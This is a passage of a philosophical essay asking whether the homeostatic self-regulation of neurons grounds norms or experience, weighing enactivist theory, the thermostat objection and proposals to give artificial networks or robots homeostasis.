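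This is a more promising way to find a norm in the robot. Approaching lights keeps its neurons in bounds, which preserves the connections that make it approach lights. Inverted vision breaks this loop, and the rewiring restores it. One could say the inversion was bad for the habit, even though the robot isn't alive. However, the connections are numbers in a computer's memory, and they would stay there even if the robot never moved again. A habit in an animal is more precarious, because the animal has to keep rebuilding the tissue that supports it.

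### Does a neuron qualify?

A neuron has more of the required features than either machine.

| System | Makes its own parts | Breaks down if its activity stops | Has a separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No | Yes | No |
| Ashby's homeostat | No | No | Yes |
| Di Paolo's robot | No | No | Yes |
| *Buchnera* | Yes | Yes | Hardly any |
| *E. coli* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron | Yes, using supplies from the body | Yes | Yes |

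A neuron builds its own proteins and membrane, and it dies if it stops pumping ions. Extreme overexcitation can also kill it by letting in too much calcium. The neuron counters overactivity by weakening its excitatory synapses, partly through changes in gene activity, much as *E. coli* switches genes when its food changes. This should satisfy Barandiaran and Moreno's requirement for a separate regulator.

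Di Paolo's definition is harder to meet, because it requires a system to distinguish between tendencies. Suppose a neuron with a set point of 5 Hz is firing at 8 Hz. Under integral control, its synapses weaken at the same speed whether its rate is rising toward 12 Hz or already falling toward 5 Hz, because that speed depends only on the present error. *E. coli* comes closer to meeting the definition, because it compares sugar concentrations over time as it swims. A neuron could do something similar with one fast and one slow calcium sensor, but models with several sensors don't establish that real neurons use them this way. On a looser reading of the definition, a neuron qualifies if it lowers its firing rate when the rate is too high and raises it when the rate is too low.

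The definition also concerns states near the limit of viability, but a neuron corrects its firing long before it is in danger. Cultured neurons normally correct a drop in firing rate from 5 to 2.5 Hz. Blocking the enzyme DHODH lowers their set point, so they stay at about 2.5 Hz. The lower rate isn't killing them in either case.

So correcting excessive firing fits the definition better than correcting insufficient firing. Chintaluri and Vogels's hypothesis would change this if it were right, because a quiet neuron would then be damaging itself. Without that hypothesis, too little firing most obviously harms the circuit, which loses the neuron's contribution.

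### Whose norms are they?

A neuron depends on blood for glucose and oxygen, and on astrocytes to clear away glutamate that could otherwise overexcite it. This dependence doesn't rule out the neuron having norms of its own, because every organism needs supplies from outside. The bacterium *Buchnera* can't live without its host, yet Barandiaran and Moreno still consider it a living system in its own right.

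The origin of the set point is a better reason to attribute the norm to the animal. Natural selection shaped regulation in *E. coli* because bacteria that regulated themselves well survived and divided. A mature cortical neuron doesn't divide, and its genes reach the next generation only through the animal's eggs or sperm. Selection therefore favoured whatever firing rates helped the animal, including rates that are worse for the neuron.

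Enactivists can reply that this assumes a theory they reject. They derive norms from how a system maintains itself now, so two identical cells would have the same norms even if one had evolved and the other had assembled by chance. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the neuron's exact set point is a norm of its own. If a neuron survives equally well firing at 2.5 and 5 Hz, its present self-maintenance can't explain why 5 Hz should be the right rate for it.

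Neurons also die for the animal's good. In a vertebrate embryo, roughly half of the motor neurons die, using their own enzymes to break themselves down. Biologists consider these deaths normal and would call it a malfunction if too many of the cells survived, so a neuron's survival can't be the only standard for whether it is working properly.

Yet a honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its colony usually dies too, and few people would conclude that the bee has no goals. A system can have its own norms and still destroy itself, provided that something else can override those norms.

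A neuron and an animal might each have norms, then. Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* describes an enactivist proposal that one organism can contain several autonomous individuals. Their norms could conflict, as may have happened in Bergmann's flies, where the inhibitory neuron APL corrected its own activity when the Kenyon cells needed more inhibition. A tumour cell is a more extreme case, since it can regulate itself well enough to thrive while it kills the animal.

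Nahas's theory leaves less room for norms in a single neuron. On this view, an agent is a system that pursues a way of life through many activities that fit together over an organism's life cycle. For a mouse, finding food, avoiding predators and raising young fit together in this way, but a cortical neuron's activities mostly make sense as contributions to the mouse's life.

The neuron therefore has, at most, a norm of staying alive, and its response to overexcitation serves that norm. The animal's needs better explain the neuron's exact set point.

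### Purpose without a direction

All of this assumes that self-maintenance can create norms. Humberto Maturana, who developed the theory of autopoiesis with Varela, did not think autopoiesis gave organisms purposes. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, argue that Maturana's version of the theory is more consistent than the enactivist one.

Enactivists often say that living things determine their own behaviour, whereas people control machines from outside. Maturana replied that every physical system responds according to its own structure. Pressing a button on a tape recorder starts the music, but the recorder's construction determines what happens next. In this sense, the recorder determines its own behaviour as much as a cell does.

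Enactivists also appeal to the circular relation between an organism and its environment. A bacterium's movements affect what it senses, which in turn affects how it moves. Villalobos and Ward accept this but point out that a circle has no beginning, end or direction. An observer can say that the bacterium's movement is directed at sugar, but the loop gives no reason to call the sugar its goal rather than any other part.

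One enactivist answer is that the bacterium itself picks out the sugar. Sucrose is food only for something that can live on it, so its value depends on the bacterium's metabolism. Villalobos and Ward compare this with a candle flame, which needs oxygen and is unaffected by argon. The flame also responds selectively to its environment in a way that keeps it burning, but nobody thinks it values oxygen. Villalobos and Ward allow that circular organisation and selective responses might together produce purposes, even though neither does so alone, but they ask enactivists to explain why.

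Adaptivity, which Villalobos and Ward don't discuss, is part of an answer. A bacterium can swim away from a place with too little sugar, but a flame can't detect that its oxygen is running low and respond. The homeostat could also detect and correct a deviation, though, so adaptivity separates bacteria from machines only when combined with self-production. Barandiaran and Moreno explain the combination by saying that an autonomous system's goal is the condition of its own existence. The homeostat's goal is different, because it would still be a homeostat wherever its magnets hung.

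That difference is real, but it may not be a difference in norms. The fact that a system can break down doesn't imply that it ought not to. Barandiaran and Moreno say that certain processes must occur for a living system to exist. In the same sense, a hurricane must draw heat from warm water, and no one concludes that hurricanes ought to continue. A hurricane that had a mechanism for steering toward warm water would last longer, but this wouldn't obviously make its survival good.

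Enactivists can reply that they never meant "ought" in a moral sense. Water is good for a plant because of how the plant lives, whether or not anyone says so. Saying so doesn't imply that anyone should water the plant, or that the plant feels better afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of a modest kind of value. However, this kind of value is very common, since things can be good for weeds and tumour cells in the same sense, and it gives a system needs rather than anything like wants.

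Weber and Varela go further. Drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas, they view the organism as an "autonomous center of concern". Villalobos and Ward trace this view to the idea that people know from experience what living involves because they are alive themselves. People do experience their lives as mattering to them, but they have both brains and metabolisms, so their experience can't show which is responsible, and it is poor evidence about whether anything matters to a bacterium or a single neuron.

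### Is surviving the only thing that can go well?

Barrett accepts that the enactivist theory of value has been fruitful but finds it ambiguous. Where enactivists define value precisely, states that threaten the system's survival are bad and all others are equal. If a neuron can survive at any firing rate between 1 and 20 Hz, then by this definition 5 Hz is no better or worse than 15 Hz.

Yet enactivists also describe organisms as growing, playing and enriching their lives, which would require some survivable states to be better than others. They can't just list the better states, because a standard fixed in advance would conflict with the idea that the system makes its own norms. Barrett thinks Di Paolo's 2005 paper left this problem unsolved. On a strict reading, an adaptive system aims only to restore itself, and it ends up better organised than before only by luck.

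Barandiaran and Moreno say that most adaptive regulation goes beyond avoiding danger and improves the system's condition, guided by a "sense of well-being". This is true of much regulation in animals, which eat before they are starving. But eating early also makes an animal less likely to starve later, so many apparent improvements may still be ways of avoiding death. Barrett's examples of creativity and enjoyment are harder to explain this way, because their link with survival is much less direct.

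More recently, Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, locate norms in behaviour instead, in how an agent's goals and practised patterns of sensing and moving depend on one another. Their main example is a well-known mistake infants make. After finding a toy several times under cover A, an infant watches someone hide it under cover B and still reaches for A. The reach doesn't threaten the infant's life, and it counts as an error without an outside judge because the habit of reaching for A conflicts with the infant's own goal of getting the toy.

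This account can explain why some survivable states are better than others, but it is further removed from homeostatic plasticity. A neuron that returns to 5 Hz regulates one variable, or perhaps a few, and has nothing like the infant's set of habits and goals that can conflict. Neurons' self-regulation may help keep such habits stable, as it did in Di Paolo's robots, but the goals would belong to the infant.

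## Why would a thermostat not count as a mind too?

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off to correct the difference. A neuron regulates its firing rate in much the same way when it adjusts its synapses until it fires at 5 Hz again. Anyone who thinks this gives the neuron a mind or experience has to explain why the thermostat has neither.

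As an argument, the objection runs:

1. If holding a variable near a target is enough for a mind or for experience, a thermostat has one.
2. A thermostat has neither.
3. So holding a variable near a target is not enough.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to deny one of them. The first is hard to deny because thermostats do hold a variable near a target. People who resist it usually make a narrower claim instead, that only some kinds of regulation are enough. One well-known writer has denied the second premise about beliefs, and another has questioned it about experience, though it seems safer than the first.

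### Three beliefs and a goal

The AI pioneer John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is sometimes correct to say a machine has beliefs and wants. He called such a description legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy's simplest case is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He gives it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gives it no beliefs about the weather, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs. He admits that describing a single thermostat this way does little to help us understand it. The description is more useful for thermostats in general, which measure temperature in different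 ways but share the same three possible beliefs.

McCarthy preferred whichever description used the fewest beliefs to account for a thing's behaviour, so in his view a stone has none. He did not treat complexity as the main test, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but it is hard to say what a car believes.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied that the "hunk of metal on the wall" is not even a candidate for real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. He thought people say that a thermostat perceives temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes. He added that if McCarthy were right, the mind would be everywhere, and the theory could not explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. He acknowledged that he had not argued that thermostats lack beliefs, but took it as a fact that any theory of the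 mind must respect.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy answered that he had never attributed beliefs to light switches and telephones. He did consider it proper to attribute them to a thermostat when a child learns that a candle under it will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a single object, but the system should still include 0 and 1.

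McCarthy and Searle were partly arguing about different things. McCarthy asked when saying that a machine has beliefs tells us something about it, whereas Searle wanted a distinction between minds and other things that doesn't depend on who is describing them. A thermostat could have beliefs in McCarthy's sense and experience nothing, so his argument doesn't count against the second premise as it applies to experience.

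### Where would experience stop?

The philosopher David Chalmers takes seriously the idea that a thermostat has experience. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, he responds to Lloyd's proposal that a simple artificial network can serve as a model of consciousness. Chalmers argues that if five units are enough for such a model, we should also be able to learn something about consciousness from one unit, and from a thermostat.

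He then looks for an ability that experience requires and a thermostat lacks. Experience doesn't require the ability to report it, because dogs and cats probably have experiences they can't report. It also doesn't seem to require thinking about one's own experiences, since people see the edges of their visual field without thinking about seeing them. Appealing to complexity is not enough without saying why experience would need it. Life, for example, needs complexity because adaptation and reproduction do. The remaining candidate is the ability to tell conditions apart and use the difference to control behaviour, which a thermostat has.

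In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers adds an argument from gradual change. Mice distinguish fewer things than people do, slugs fewer than mice, and a thermostat only two or three. Experience could plausibly become simpler along the same scale. If it disappeared at some point, a single extra part would make the difference between a system with no experience and one with some, which seems arbitrary. A thermostat that can heat, cool or do nothing would then have three very simple experiences, without thoughts, intelligence or a sense of self.

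This argument is weaker than it looks, because small changes can have abrupt effects. For example, slightly stronger connections can push a network past criticality. Experience might likewise begin at a boundary that isn't arbitrary. Chalmers allows that it could begin at a particular point, though he regards the question as open. He also considers the possibility that only systems that amplify information, or process it in certain ways, have experience.

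His argument about thermostats, even if right, does not depend on their regulating anything. It would apply equally to a device that lit one of three lamps according to the temperature without heating or cooling the room. A conscious thermostat would not explain experience either. His commentary on Lloyd concludes that simple and complex models both describe processing without explaining why any experience should accompany it, and that this problem is easier to see in the simple ones.

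### Is there any temperature for a thermostat?

Romain Brette, who describes neurons as living units, doubts that thermostats are conscious, but unlike Searle, he doesn't rely on intuition. In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, he points out that nobody knows whether anything other than a brain is conscious, so a theory isn't wrong just because its conclusion sounds odd.

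Brette draws one argument from the television series *Bewitched*, in which Samantha twitches her nose and everyone else freezes. Afterwards they haven't noticed anything, and Brette thinks it is clear that they experienced nothing while frozen. He argues that time is also frozen for a thermostat that stays in its "cold" state. But the argument doesn't cover the moments when the thermostat switches. A real thermostat also isn't frozen between switches. In many thermostats, a metal strip keeps bending as the room warms, even while the output stays the same. Chalmers shares the intuition that experience needs some activity, and doesn't know whether an unchanging thermostat would have any experience.

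Brette's other argument is better. The thermostat receives a signal with two values, and only an outside observer can connect that signal to temperature. If an engineer replaced the sensor with a random number generator, the thermostat itself would work the same way.

Brette accepts that a brain also receives only signals, but suggests that it can model how those signals change when it acts. An ordinary thermostat can't do this, because it has no memory and its signal always determines its action. If it could choose when to heat and remember the results, it could learn that the signal changes some time after the heating starts, and changes back after a delay that depends on how long the heating was on. These rules would amount to a crude concept of temperature.

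This is a good reason to think that a thermostat isn't conscious of temperature, but it doesn't rule out the experience Chalmers has in mind, a bare flash without concepts. It also counts against single neurons being conscious. A neuron that strengthens its synapses when its calcium is low is following a fixed rule, like the thermostat, and synaptic scaling doesn't require the neuron to model the effects of its actions.

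### Five cases

The narrower claims accept that a wall thermostat has no mind and try to identify what it lacks. Five systems make it possible to compare them:

- **Wall thermostat:** it runs on mains power and controls the heating in a room.
- **Battery-warming thermostat:** it sits outdoors with a solar panel, and its battery fails below 0°C. It warms the battery whenever the temperature drops to 5°C, and if it ever fails to do so it stops working.
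- **Bacterium:** it swims toward sugar.
- **Cultured neuron:** it returns to 5 Hz after a drug changes its firing.
- **Recharging robot:** it drives to a charger when its power runs low.

| Proposed requirement | Wall thermostat | Battery-warming thermostat | Bacterium | Cultured neuron | Recharging robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its regulation keeps it going | No | Yes | Yes | Not usually | Yes |
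| It makes its own parts | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| It regulates several variables | No | No | Yes | Only if its whole chemistry counts | If the designer adds them |
| Nobody else chose its target | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless an experimenter moves it | No |
| No further requirement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The enactivist standard rules out a wall thermostat, because its existence doesn't depend on the temperature it maintains, but it doesn't rule out the battery-warming thermostat or the robot, which do depend on what they regulate. It also excludes most homeostatic plasticity, because a neuron can survive well away from its set point. Counting the neuron's ion pumps as regulation would include the neuron, but the machines would still qualify. They could qualify even if failed regulation had to cause permanent breakdown, because an engineer could choose a battery that cold destroys.

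Requiring a system to make its own parts works better, since it separates the two cells from the three machines. Enactivists combine this requirement with adaptivity, a living system's capacity to steer away from the limits of what it can survive. But a liver cell makes its own parts too, so the requirement gives homeostatic plasticity no special importance. If self-production and regulation are enough for experience, then every cell that regulates itself has experience, including bacteria. Anyone who finds that incredible has to add another condition.

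It might not exclude machines for ever, either. McCarthy's 1979 paper describes a pattern that the mathematician John von Neumann designed for a grid of simple units. The pattern follows stored instructions to build a complete copy of itself. Later researchers showed that this is possible even in a grid whose units are either on or off. A pattern that used the same method to replace its own damaged parts would arguably qualify, and a computer could run it. A defender who insists on real chemistry has to explain why it matters when the organisation is the same.

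The number of regulated variables is a less promising criterion. The climate control in an office building may regulate temperature, humidity and fresh air, and these interact, because cooling the air raises its relative humidity. If regulating three variables were enough for a mind, the building would have one, and an engineer could meet a higher threshold by adding more variables. A neuron regulates its ion concentrations and ATP as well as its firing, so the whole cell would meet the criterion, but if only its average firing rate counts, it fails along with the wall thermostat. Chalmers's point about complexity applies here too, since a defender of this criterion should explain what the extra variables make possible.

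Searle's remark about tools suggests that a thermostat also differs because people choose its target for their own purposes. However, no living thing chooses its own first targets. Natural selection shaped those of the bacterium and the neuron. If having a target that came from outside disqualifies a system, it disqualifies both cells, as well as the system that regulates human body temperature.

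It would be just as strange to disqualify a thermostat only because a person chose its set point. Styr and colleagues used a drug to lower the set point of cultured neurons, and it would be odd if this removed a mind the neurons had before. Chalmers similarly objects to theories on which experience requires a purpose, since two identical systems could then differ in experience only because of their history.

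An engineer could also let the battery-warming thermostat try several temperatures and keep the one at which the battery lasted longest. The engineer would have chosen the method, but no one would have chosen the temperature. The defender must then either accept that this simple machine qualifies or explain why natural selection's method for finding targets is different.

The remaining option is to accept that all five systems have experience. This avoids drawing a line between them, but it has serious drawbacks. If every neuron has some experience, a brain contains billions of subjects besides the person, who has no access to what they feel. Chalmers finds it harder to believe that one brain has many related experiences than that a thermostat is conscious. A neuron would also have experience simply because it carries information, whether or not it regulated its firing.

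### Enough, or only necessary?

Most of these difficulties affect only the claim that self-regulation is enough for a mind. Self-regulation could still be necessary. A tank of oxygen doesn't burn, but fire still needs oxygen. Similarly, a thermostat without experience isn't evidence that experience can exist without regulation.

To show that consciousness doesn't require self-regulation, we would need an example of a conscious system that doesn't regulate itself. Chalmers imagines a silicon brain with the same organisation as a human one, and argues that it might be conscious although it would arguably not be alive. Biological naturalists reject this because they don't think the right organisation is enough for consciousness. But even if Chalmers is right, his example is a better argument that consciousness doesn't require life than that it doesn't require regulation. If the silicon brain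 copied a human brain closely enough, its units would also adjust their connections to keep their activity in range.

The evidence that self-regulation is necessary for experience isn't strong either. Every creature that people confidently regard as conscious regulates itself, but so does all other known life, including plants and bacteria. We would see this pattern whether regulation were necessary for experience or only for staying alive.

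The distinction also matters for Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), which connects consciousness with life. *Steam-engine naturalism*, a commentary that calls Seth's position problematic, describes him as arguing that only some biological systems are conscious and as trying to refute the possibility of artificial consciousness. If only some living things are conscious, then neither being alive nor the self-regulation that all living things share is enough for consciousness, so the thermostat is no objection to his view. "Refute" overstates Seth's position, since he concludes that conscious AI is unlikely along current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

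Both this commentary and another by Godfrey-Smith (2025), *Commentary on Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, disagree with a position that Seth bases on predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their inputs and correcting the errors. Seth also draws on the free energy principle, which extends a similar idea to living systems in general. Godfrey-Smith welcomes Seth's biological naturalism but thinks these theories are probably the wrong way to develop it. If he is right, consciousness could depend on life for reasons that have little to do with reducing errors, which is what a thermostat does.

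## Would adding homeostasis to an artificial network bring it closer to experience?

An engineer could give an artificial network something like homeostasis in at least five ways. In order of how closely they imitate a living thing, the engineer could:

1. add a penalty during training that keeps average activity near a target
2. give each unit a slow set point of its own
3. let the network's mistakes impair its own working
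4. make the machine regulate its real energy supply and wear
5. build hardware that replaces its own parts

Computational functionalists should expect the penalty to make little difference to experience, because it acts only during training, by changing the weights. If the trained weights were copied into an identical but untrained network, both networks would carry out the same computation, so if computation is all that matters, either both have experience or neither does.

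A slow set point affects the computation only while it keeps adjusting, and engineers usually fix it when training ends. Even if they left it running, the leading computational theories of consciousness don't require one. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* summarises them as requiring a system to share information widely among its parts, to represent its own mental states, or to model its own attention. Biological naturalists shouldn't expect a penalty or a set point to bring a network closer to experience either, because a unit that misses its target loses nothing it needs to exist.

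### A network that can spoil its own learning

*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) criticises earlier "homeostatic" networks, including Di Paolo's robots, for only keeping arbitrary values within a range. Nothing those networks did could damage them. Man and colleagues instead built a network in which the objects it recognises affect how well it can learn.

The network classifies images of handwritten digits. Its learning rate, the size of the changes that training makes to its weights, starts at 0.005. A digit from 5 to 9 can raise the rate by 0.0005, and a digit from 0 to 4 can lower it by the same amount. At every hundredth image, the network either applies or rejects this change. Suppose it classifies one of these images as a 7 while the rate is 0.005. The program simulates training the network on recent images at that rate and at 0.0055. If the higher rate gives better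 accuracy on those images, the network applies the increase.

The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits. After 0 and 9 are swapped, every image of a 0 counts as a 9, so its effect on the learning rate reverses too. Without swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate. At 500 swaps per pass through the data, or one every 100 images, that network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. A network whose learning rate drifted randomly gave erratic results.

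Regulating the learning rate clearly helped, but the network was in less danger than this description suggests. In the published pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on how the network classifies it. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the program tests a higher rate, and the network gets that rate if it accepts. By contrast, an animal that mistakes a poisonous berry for a safe one still gets the poison. The learning rate also has no set point. It rose when swaps were frequent and mostly stayed up when they became rare, which is closer to automatic tuning than to homeostasis. Even in the worst case, where ten reductions bring the rate to zero, the network would stop learning but keep classifying digits.

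Man and colleagues describe feelings as the mental expression of how well a body is staying within the range compatible with life, at least in organisms that can form mental states. They suggest that a machine with something at stake could have a "feeling-like device" for evaluating its own behaviour, but they don't claim that this network feels anything. A functionalist might find the network more interesting than one with set points, because it predicts how a choice would affect itself before making it. A biological naturalist can answer that a falling learning rate doesn't threaten anything alive.

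### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists have a well-known argument that being alive makes no difference to experience. In this thought experiment, a person's neurons are replaced one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the person goes on talking and acting as before. If experience depended on living cells, Chalmers argues, there would be a stage at which the person saw a bright red shirt as dull pink while sincerely calling it bright red. He also imagines a switch between part of a brain and its silicon copy. Each flip would then change the person's experience without the person noticing. Chalmers finds both results very hard to believe, and concludes that two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same experience.

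Chalmers accepts that consciousness could fade gradually, but he finds it implausible that an attentive person could fail to notice. Saad makes this point in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* to correct critics, who sometimes treat Chalmers's argument as the fallacy that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. Seth replies that people do miss changes in their own experience, but Saad points out that the experiments Seth cites typically involve changes people weren't attending to. Seth also repeats Ned Block's charge that the argument assumes its conclusion, but Block has since told Saad that he changed his mind about this.

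In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Rosa Cao doubts that silicon parts could do a neuron's job at all, because evolution has tangled the brain's signalling with its metabolism. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a transmitter that passes through cell membranes. Seth explains that a silicon part would have to detect it in too many places to be feasible.

Cao also suggests counting changes inside a neuron as part of its output, since they alter how it will respond later. Homeostatic plasticity is a clear example. A silicon part that copied a neuron's spikes but lacked synaptic scaling might respond like the neuron at first, but not after two days of reduced input. Chalmers's silicon parts would need homeostasis too, so his argument can't show that a network without it would have experience.

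Cao says her argument is compatible with Chalmers's conclusion. The same organisation might always bring the same experience, even if only something very like a neuron could have that organisation. Seth argues that imagining silicon with this organisation, as a functionalist may ask us to do, tells us little about actual machines, because the laws of nature probably rule it out.

Homeostatic plasticity also provides some evidence against Cao. Model neurons can fire in nearly the same way with several-fold differences in their ion channels, because one channel compensates for another. Aizawa and Gillett, whom Cao cites, argue that such compensation shows that one function can have different physical bases. However, all these combinations consist of protein channels in a cell membrane, so they show that a neuron can work with variations in its usual materials, but not that it could work with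 silicon.

### Real batteries and real wear

A robot that slows its processors when its battery runs low, and rests a joint that is wearing out, regulates something physical, and it stops working if that regulation fails. Seth accepts that such a robot could have real homeostasis, though it would be non-biological and the robot would not produce its own parts as a living cell does.

Whether this brings the robot closer to experience depends partly on why energy should matter. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (Thagard, 2022) argues that real information processing depends on energy, that energy depends on materials, and that information processing therefore depends on materials. Thagard admits that the argument isn't strictly deductive, and concludes only that the independence of mind from material fails in important real cases. Even this goes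 too far if it means that thinking needs one particular material, because different materials can supply energy, as petrol and batteries do for cars.

Thagard has better evidence about energy use. He cites an estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, 25 million times the brain's 20 watts. But the figure depends heavily on the chip's design. IBM's TrueNorth, which imitates some features of the brain, runs a million artificial neurons on 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion of them, the number of neurons in a human brain, would use about 6 kilowatts, although they are far simpler than real neurons. Thagard also argues that slow or wasteful thinking would be useless to an animal that has to escape predators. That explains why evolution favoured efficient brains, but a slow mind that used a lot of energy might still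 have experiences. Saad similarly argues that using less energy would make an AI more like a brain but no more likely to be conscious.

Seth draws a different conclusion from the energy that computing requires. An ordinary computer uses energy to keep every 1 a 1, which lets a program run identically on another machine. He argues that brains are too energy-efficient to do this. If they compute at all, their computations probably can't be separated from the tissue that carries them out.

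Milinkovic and Aru build a theory on this idea, which they call biological computationalism. Their summary, Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), lists three properties of computation in brains. It is hybrid, combining discrete events such as spikes with continuous changes such as shifts in voltage. Its levels are inseparable, so a change in ion channels changes what the whole brain computes. A limited energy supply shapes all of it. They say that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate." *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that they would accept any material that reproduced these properties, so they don't restrict consciousness to carbon-based life.

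The robot with a battery has at most the third property. Its energy supply limits what it can do, but an engineer could copy its program onto another robot. A chip that computed with continuous voltages, and whose results depended on its own physical quirks, would come closer to Milinkovic and Aru's standard even without homeostasis. Not every theory would therefore rank the five additions in the same order.

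It is also unclear why these properties should matter. Milinkovic and Aru point out that experience is unified and sensitive to context, as biological computation is. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they haven't yet shown that consciousness consists in such computation, rather than just occurring in brains that compute this way.

### Does the machine have to be alive?

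Seth's own case for biological naturalism starts from conscious perception, which he thinks is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the body, and they serve more to control it than to describe it. For example, the brain can regulate blood sugar by predicting a normal level and prompting a meal to make the prediction come true. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this kind of regulation. Each neuron also has to keep itself alive, so he finds no level at which living material merely runs a program. He cites metabolic spikes to show how a cell's upkeep could directly affect its signals.

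Other researchers have asked whether this connects life with consciousness or only with brains. Matthias Michel, in a commentary that Saad quotes, observes that people also digest, fight infections and sleep dreamlessly because of their living bodies, so self-maintenance doesn't distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones. Seth claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, but he still needs a reason for that claim. Saad and another commentator, Leonard Dung, both conclude that his article doesn't give one.

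Reichert asks in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?* why it should matter for consciousness that animals consist of cells that regenerate. Brains do many things that computers don't, but perhaps only some of them matter for experience, and a computer might be able to reproduce those. He adds that AI could be conscious even if computational functionalism is false, because the material could matter and silicon could be one of the suitable materials. He concludes that Seth's arguments justify uncertainty about conscious AI, but not Seth's view that it is unlikely along current trajectories. This seems right, because showing that a brain's functions may be inseparable from its material doesn't show that experience depends on the inseparable part.

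Living tissue might not be enough either. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) draws on Nasuto and Bishop's argument that building neurons into a computing system doesn't automatically give its activity any meaning of its own. The neurons would also have to keep the self-maintaining organisation they have in an animal.

If organisation is what counts, a machine might have it. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a candidate, a solar-powered robot that moves toward light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power. When it detects a fault in its left leg, it orders a new part, checks that the part is compatible and installs it. If one of its three processors fails, the robot ejects it and runs on the other two until a replacement arrives. It also inspects its plastic shell for cracks, and may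 have to reject fake parts that would ruin it.

Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building this robot with standard AI and engineering, and he considers it minimally autopoietic, or self-producing. He anticipates several objections. The robot depends on deliveries, but people also need vitamins they can't make. It replaces parts only occasionally, but an engineer could put it in acid that constantly eats away its shell, so it would have to keep coating itself with lacquer. Unlike an animal with living cells, it doesn't maintain itself at many levels, but he sees no reason why autopoiesis should require this.

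The comparison with vitamins is the weakest of these replies. A cell takes in small molecules and uses them to make its own enzymes, including those that carry out this production. Schwitzgebel's robot receives finished processors and at most joins a few pieces into a leg, while the factory does nearly all of the production. Counting the factory as part of the system would answer this objection, but the system would then be an automated industry rather than a robot. His argument succeeds against the claim that self-production is impossible in silicon, but it doesn't show that a few additions to present robots would achieve it.

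One reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested a deeper obstacle, which is that a neuron's function includes building and maintaining a neuron. A silicon part with the same function would have to build neurons, because building silicon parts would be a different function. The reader didn't think this ruled out machine consciousness, since a system that maintains itself differently might have a different kind of experience.

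Seth does not require life to be carbon-based, so he could accept a self-building machine as living. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks this leads to a dilemma. Engineers may soon give machines most of the properties Seth discusses, including continuous-time processing and bodies. Biological naturalists must then either set a low bar for calling such machines alive or keep redefining life as whatever machines still lack. An example in Seth's article supports Kleiner's argument. Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure silicon chips, and some of the resulting circuits worked only in a particular physical layout or at certain room temperatures. These circuits weren't alive, even though their function depended on their material. *Diverse Intelligence* adds that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make any firm limit on the possible materials unconvincing.

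Kleiner escapes the dilemma by defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single formal description captures what makes organisms capable of an experience such as pain. But this definition doesn't mention metabolism or self-maintenance, so it gives no reason to expect that homeostasis would bring a machine closer to experience. Seth titled his reply to commentators *The Stuff Matters*, so he evidently still thinks the material is important.

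The table sets out what the three main positions imply about each addition.

| Addition | Computational functionalism | Biological computationalism | Biological naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | Matters only if it leads to the right computation | No closer | No closer |
| Slow set points | Matter only if the right computation includes them | No closer | No closer |
| Mistakes that impair learning | Possibly closer, if consciousness requires a system to evaluate its own condition | No closer, since the program is still separate from the hardware | No closer, since nothing living is at stake |
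| Control of real energy and wear | No closer than the same control in a simulation | Slightly closer | Slightly closer, but the machine doesn't produce itself |
| Hardware that rebuilds itself | No closer than the same process in a simulation | Closer only if its computation is also hybrid and inseparable from the hardware | Much closer if the machine counts as living, though life may not be enough |

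### Freezing the set points for a minute

Homeostatic plasticity may be too slow to be part of experience. Suppose a neuron's input halves, its firing rate drops from 5 Hz to 2.5 Hz, and synaptic scaling makes up half of the remaining shortfall every four hours. In the first minute, scaling makes up about 0.3 per cent of the shortfall, or 0.007 Hz, so the neuron fires about 150 times in that minute with or without scaling.

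Experience can change completely within a second, as when someone opens their eyes. If a drug froze every set point and slow correction in a person's brain for a minute, their receptors and ion channels would hardly differ, and their neurons would fire almost exactly as they would have anyway. The person should notice nothing. Freezing the corrections for weeks could be disastrous, because learning might push some circuits into seizures and others into silence. This suggests that homeostatic plasticity supports experience without being part of it.

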